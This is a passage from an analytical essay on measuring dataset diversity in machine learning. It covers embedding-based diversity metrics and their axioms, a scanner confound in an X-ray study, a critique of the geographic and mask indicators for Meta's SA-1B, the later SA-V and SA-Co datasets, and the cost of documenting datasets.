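Across the five training sets, none of the image or metadata scores that work without a reference dataset had a rank correlation above 0.4 with AUC. One score that did better, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the training images with the test images, so a curator would need the test set to use it. The highest correlation, 0.8, was for a score of how much the radiologists' reports differ in meaning. But its five values all round to 0.52, and with only five training sets, a random ordering would do at least as well about one time in 15. The experiment is too small to show that diversity metrics don't predict accuracy, but it does show that curators shouldn't assume they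 do.

Sourget and colleagues found that a model trained on X-rays from both a Philips scanner and another scanner did worse on cases from the non-Philips scanner than a model that had never seen an image from it. Adding a second scanner ought to help, since a radiology resident told them that the scanner is the main source of diversity in X-rays. However, 270 of the 306 cases came from the Philips scanner, which took only half of the images, so a model trained on both could learn that an image from the non-Philips scanner is probably healthy. The test set had only three cases from the non-Philips scanner, but the far more numerous healthy patients also showed a clear split by scanner.

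VQA had the same problem, in that models could guess the answer from the wording of the question. A curator who adds a new source to increase diversity should check how the labels are distributed within it, and no diversity score in this study would have measured that.

### Which score to trust

Nguyen and Ploeger criticize Zhao's team for saying little about how to measure diversity. That criticism applies most clearly here, because the position paper has only one paragraph on diversity metrics. Zhao's team recommends established metrics and tells curators to try several embeddings suited to their definition, but doesn't explain what to do when the results conflict or question whether the metrics are valid. Nguyen and Ploeger propose applying measurement theory to the metrics as well, for example by testing whether a metric can distinguish datasets known to differ in diversity.

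The two of them then did so with colleagues at Utrecht University in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, from October 2026. They built series of five datasets in which only richness, evenness or disparity increased. In one series, the number of topics went from 10 to 50 while everything else stayed the same. They checked whether each of 21 measures put the five datasets in the right order. Six measures did so almost perfectly for all three components on simulated points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the distances between items, had the best average rank correlation at 0.88, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77.

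The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of items, did so poorly on the Wikipedia sentences that the team advises against it. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example of how it can fail. Sixteen points in a square, stacked four to a corner, have an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible. If the points are spread over the whole square, the average falls to 0.71.

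Mironov and Prokhorenkova, who presented their work at ICML 2025, approach the problem from theory. They propose three axioms for a good measure when the number of items is fixed:

- Monotonicity: if some distances between items grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with something new must raise the score.
- Continuity: the score must not jump when distances change by a tiny amount.

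None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfies all three axioms. The Vendi Score fails the first. In their example, moving one of three points on a circle away from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard to compute, which in practice makes them too slow for anything except small collections.

In October 2026, Ban, Roh and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, for items that are points in ordinary Euclidean space, as embeddings usually are. They put a smooth bump of volume 1 around each point and measure the volume that the bumps cover, counting overlaps once. Two points at a distance r score 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. The user sets σ, the scale at which two items start to count as different. This measure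 satisfies all three axioms. The exact algorithms work in up to three dimensions, and a fast approximation covers higher ones. The general problem, for distances of any kind, is still open.

Whether curators should adopt the axioms depends on what they mean by diversity, because the axioms leave almost no room for evenness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that under uniqueness and continuity, a diversity score can't depend on which items the duplicates copy. If 100 images are all copies of two originals, a 50/50 split must get the same score as a 99/1 split. The Vendi Score gives 2 for the first and about 1.06 for the second, which is what someone who cares about balance would want. The Utrecht team calls the axioms and its own benchmark complementary, but the two conflict on evenness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova say they use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, and the axioms make sense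 for coverage.

The size of a difference is also hard to interpret. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) released a free software package with 22 measures and tried it on texts from one to four sources, such as news and GitHub. As sources were added, the Vendi Score rose from 90 to 203, while Graph Entropy, which won the benchmark, stayed between 6,897 and 6,902 and dipped slightly at the second source. One of the nine researchers who tested the package said the documentation gave little help in deciding "whether a difference is meaningful". Su and colleagues have since added a section on interpreting the scores.

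The newer work gives people who want to rank English text collections by variety of meaning a tested shortlist of measures and identifies a popular one to avoid, although the ranking of measures can change with the embedding model. The evidence for images is much thinner. There is hardly any work on the social side of diversity, which Nguyen and Ploeger particularly wanted researchers to measure better. The closest attempt is a metadata score in the X-ray study that combines age and sex with the scanner and the angle of the image. Nguyen and Ploeger also note that similarity scores don't reveal what is missing from a dataset. A curator with image counts by country can see which countries need more images, so where good categories exist, it makes sense to start with the counts and use an embedding-based score as a supplement.

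## The Segment Anything case study and the cost of documentation

Zhao and colleagues examine Meta's SA-1B dataset in their paper's only labeled case study. They chose it because it was recent, clearly documented, and typical of the very large datasets that researchers build for foundation models (general models that others adapt to many tasks). The good documentation makes it a fairly easy case, since they would have had much less to examine in many of the datasets they surveyed.

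SA-1B contains 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks, which are outlines of objects or parts of objects. Meta used it to train the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever a user clicks on. The masks have no labels to identify what they outline, such as a dog or a lamp. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes how Meta made the dataset and includes a datasheet, which answers a standard list of questions about it.

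### The definition and the five indicators

In its datasheet, Meta calls the data "more geographically diverse than its predecessors" and hopes this will lead to fairer models. Zhao and colleagues suggest defining geographic diversity more concretely, as variety in the countries where people took the photos and in how rich those countries are. They add a second kind of diversity, variety in how objects look, and suggest relating the definition to earlier geographically diverse datasets such as Dollar Street.

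Zhao and colleagues seem to have constructed part of this definition themselves, from the size, shape and number of masks, which Meta's team reports as properties of the dataset. Under the paper's framework, curators should define diversity before they measure it. A definition derived from the measurements will always fit them, so it can't be used to check whether the curator measured the right thing.

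| Indicator | How Meta measured it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Place names in the photo's caption | Some names are ambiguous |
| National income level | World Bank category for that country | Repeats any error in the country |
| Object size | √(mask area / image area) | Depends on which masks the model draws |
| Object complexity | 1 − mask area / area of its convex hull | Every shape without dents or holes scores 0 |
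| Number of objects | Number of masks in the image | One object can have several masks |

An object's relative size is the square root of the fraction of the image that its mask covers. For example, a mask of 10,000 pixels in an image of a million pixels covers 0.01 of the image, so the object's relative size is 0.1.

The convex hull in the next row is the shape a rubber band would form around the mask. An L-shaped mask made of three unit squares has an area of 3. Its hull also includes a triangle of area 0.5 in the inner corner of the L, so the hull's area is 3.5 and the complexity is 1 − 3/3.5, or about 0.14.

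Zhao and colleagues praise these indicators as clear and well defined, which seems fair for the last three, since anyone can recompute them from the released masks. But a clear indicator can still be a poor measure of the construct. Meta designed SAM to return more than one mask for a single click because a click is ambiguous. A point on a shirt, for example, can produce one mask for the shirt and another for the person wearing it. The "number of objects" is therefore a count of masks, some nested inside others, and the case study doesn't mention the difference.

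### Where the photos come from

The photos have no location data, so Mintun and colleagues used software to find place names in the captions. They matched each name first to countries, then provinces, then cities. They admit that "Georgia" could be the country or the US state. If a caption mentions only Georgia, this order would presumably assign the photo to the country, even if the photographer was in Atlanta.

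Zhao and colleagues repeat this criticism and add that country labels hide differences within a country, which can lead to stereotyped portrayals of its people. The income indicator has the same problem, because a photo of a luxury hotel in a poor country counts as low-income. The indicator also adds no independent evidence, since it only groups the same countries by income.

"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" also criticizes Meta for not disclosing its instructions to photographers. There may not have been any instructions, because Meta licensed the photos from a company that works with photographers. The photos date from many different years up to 2022, so most of them probably existed before Meta asked for them. Meta did not explain, however, how it or the company picked these 11 million photos.

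Meta did publish the regional and income shares, alongside those of two older datasets, COCO and Open Images. The effective numbers are calculated from these shares with the earlier entropy formula for evenness.

| Share of images | SA-1B | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 36.2% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 49.8% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
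| North America | 7.7% | 48.3% | 42.8% |
| *Effective number of regions (out of 5)* | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| High-income countries | 54.0% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Middle-income countries | 45.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| *Effective number of income levels (out of 3)* | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

SA-1B's photos are spread slightly less evenly across regions than those in the datasets it was supposed to improve on. They are heavily concentrated in Europe and Asia, while the earlier datasets were heavily concentrated in North America and Europe. Africa has a quarter of the countries in Meta's count but less than 3% of the photos. SA-1B is clearly more even across income levels, but almost entirely because it has more photos from middle-income countries.

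Whether SA-1B is "more geographically diverse" therefore depends on how the photos are grouped. Counting by country would probably favour SA-1B, because almost half of COCO's photos come from a North American group of only four countries. The comparison is also rough, because Meta's team found locations for only 24% of COCO's training images and 18% of Open Images', and took them from Flickr's records instead of captions.

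SA-1B has a lot of data from every region in absolute terms. Even Africa has about 300,000 photos and 28 million masks. If users knew which photos were European, they could delete most of them and keep a large, balanced dataset, as with dataset B in the earlier example. They can't tell, because the photo company did not allow Meta to release the captions, and Meta did not release the countries it inferred from them.

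### Testing the evaluation

The case study's main complaint about evaluation is that Meta shows where the photos come from but doesn't validate their geographic diversity. Objects look different around the world, so Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the kinds of objects in each region, or displaying masks from different regions side by side. The first suggestion would require someone to label the objects.

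Meta's team did make one regional comparison. The average number of masks per photo is between 94 and 108 in every region and income group. The model draws about as many masks in African photos as in European ones, but this doesn't show whether the objects differ. Comparing SAM's accuracy across regions would test the hope for fairer models more directly, but the fairness section of *Segment Anything* compares it across perceived gender, age and skin tone instead.

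Zhao and colleagues are more generous about the masks, but part of their reasoning is wrong. They note that SA-1B's masks resemble those of earlier datasets in complexity but vary more in size and in number per image, and they conclude that this shows convergent validity. The similarity in complexity fits that conclusion, because two ways of collecting data gave similar results. The greater variety may be exactly what Meta wanted, but it is a difference from earlier datasets, so it doesn't show convergent validity.

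SA-1B may not even have greater variety in mask size. Mintun and colleagues write that it has a larger percentage of small and medium masks, which could mean that the sizes vary more or just that the masks are smaller.

The mask counts have a bigger problem, because a model generated every mask in SA-1B. Annotators first worked with early versions of SAM to produce 10.2 million masks, and Meta trained the model on them. The model then generated the other 99.1% of the masks, and Meta released only those.

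To make SA-1B's masks, Meta's team prompted the model with a grid of 1,024 points on each photo and smaller grids on 20 zoomed-in sections. They discarded masks that fell below quality thresholds chosen partly to get "a large number of masks". SA-1B has 36 times as many masks per image as Open Images. Some of that gap may come from busier photos, but some must come from the model's settings and the high resolution of the originals. Meta could have separated these causes by running the model with the same settings on Open Images photos and on SA-1B photos shrunk to the same size.

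Zhao and colleagues ask whether the variety of objects was deliberate or a byproduct of scale. Meta's paper gives a partial answer for the masks. In the second stage of annotation, the team showed annotators photos in which the model had already outlined the obvious objects and asked them to outline the rest. The stated purpose was to make the masks more diverse, and the average number per image rose from 44 to 72. It is still unclear whether the variety in the photos themselves was deliberate.

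The case study doesn't address reliability, although Meta had some relevant evidence. Professional annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks in 500 random photos. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90% (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). Mintun and colleagues compare this with an overlap of 85–91% between human annotators in earlier work. The comparison probably favours the model, because annotators editing a finished mask could leave it alone if it looked acceptable, while two people who each draw a mask from scratch have more room to disagree.

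### Meta's later datasets

Meta's next segmentation dataset, SA-V, fixes some of these problems. It contains 50,900 videos that crowdworkers in 47 countries filmed for it. *SAM 2* (2024) charts the crowdworkers' countries and self-reported demographics. Meta's researchers disclose that they encouraged varied subject matter without setting themes, and that they urged, but did not require, the company that hired the crowdworkers to recruit a diverse group. They also acknowledge that they did not achieve parity across groups.

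These demographics describe the people behind the camera. The datasheet states that the dataset doesn't identify groups among the people on screen, so readers still have no figures on their diversity.

SA-V also separates human from automatic work. Of its 642,600 masklets (masks that follow an object through a video), the model generated 451,700, which annotators then checked. Meta reports figures with and without these automatic masklets. SA-V has 53 times as many masks as the largest earlier dataset of its kind, but only 15 times as many without them. Zhao's team is unlikely to have influenced the better collection process, because filming ended in March 2024, four months before ICML.

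*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) shifts the meaning of diversity again, this time emphasising variety in concepts and visual domains. Its dataset, SA-Co, pairs images with short phrases such as "yellow school bus". The main training set has 4 million different phrases. The team drew some of them from a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts and, to make the distribution more even, held back phrases that were already common.

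They also define a domain explicitly but loosely, as "a unique distribution of text and visual data". The most carefully annotated part of their benchmark has seven domains, but all its images come from two sources, a web-scraped collection and SA-1B. Domains such as "food and drink" and "sports equipment" differ in the kinds of things the phrases refer to, so someone who reads "seven domains" as seven sources would be misled.

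Carion and colleagues report how well SA-Co's annotators agree, a reliability check that Zhao and colleagues recommend for image datasets. Three people annotated the same items independently. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, two randomly chosen annotators scored 55.5, and the best-matching pair for each item scored 76.2. Carion and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous phrases, so they keep all three answers and compare the model with whichever one its output matches best.

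### Who pays for documentation

Meta documented SA-1B unusually well, but a contract still prevents outsiders from checking where any single photo came from. Zhao and colleagues expect such problems to grow as curators hand more of the data collection to outside companies. They write that this may improve quality and speed, but that the dataset's publishers no longer know details such as how the company recruited participants or checked their work.

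"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" also concedes that documentation takes a lot of work, which research communities and employers undervalue. Many widely used datasets lack documentation, so someone would have to document those as well as new ones. The paper adds that careful curation may make it harder to build very large datasets. It doesn't estimate the time or money its recommendations would take. It cites a journal for data-centric research and the datasets track at NeurIPS as signs of progress.

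Andrews blames research culture as well as curators and reviewers. He told AIhub that researchers often underreport negative results and may leave out a comparison or plot because it would make their paper look worse. This is part of his case for reviewing the whole collection process. Meta's regional table is a good example of the disclosure he wants, since it shows that Africa's share is slightly lower in SA-1B than in COCO. But his advice will only work if reviewers don't punish curators for disclosing weaknesses, because reviewers see what curators choose to report, and it is often safer for curators to leave weaknesses out.

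For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang worked on both papers, and Sony funded both, so the interviews are not independent support for the position paper, but they show in more detail why curators might not follow its advice.

Money was a problem at every stage. One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans and still struggled to find them. Another described data as "a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research. Some vendors refused to reveal who their workers were or exactly what they earned, so curators couldn't report annotators' demographics or pay, which reviewers might want to know. In some countries it may be illegal to ask annotators about parts of their personal lives.

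Geographic diversity was especially hard to achieve. One participant found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but few from African and Middle Eastern countries. Another pointed out that photographers in some regions would first need smartphones. The low share of African images in datasets like SA-1B may therefore reflect what is cheaply available as much as carelessness, although Meta had more money than most of these curators.

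Several of the interviews also cast doubt on the tests in the position paper. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing a new dataset with similar older ones, but a curator who had built a geographically diverse dataset couldn't find a fair comparison and said "you are arguing in circles". Curators who wanted a range of opinions worried that reviewers would still demand high agreement between annotators. The position paper warns against this, but the warning helps only if the reviewer accepts it.

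One participant objected to the idea that fairness can be measured at all. This objection goes beyond the effort of documentation, because the framework assumes that a construct has measurable indicators. It applies less strongly to a modest claim such as "photos from 63 countries" than to a claim that a dataset is fair.

The interviews can't show how common each barrier is. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came mostly from North America and Europe, and people who volunteer to talk about fair datasets probably care more about documentation than most curators do. The researchers' recommendations are mainly for institutions. For example, they want funders to pay for maintenance and the field to set minimum standards for workers' pay.

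Curators can follow some of the advice without waiting for those changes, since writing a definition or publishing existing image counts takes little time. Repeating a collection or hiring several groups of annotators is expensive, and if reviewers required it for every dataset, they would favour companies like Meta over small university teams. Curators who buy data can also negotiate publication rights before they sign. If Meta had secured the right to publish just the country for each photo, users could have checked its geographic claim and balanced the dataset themselves.
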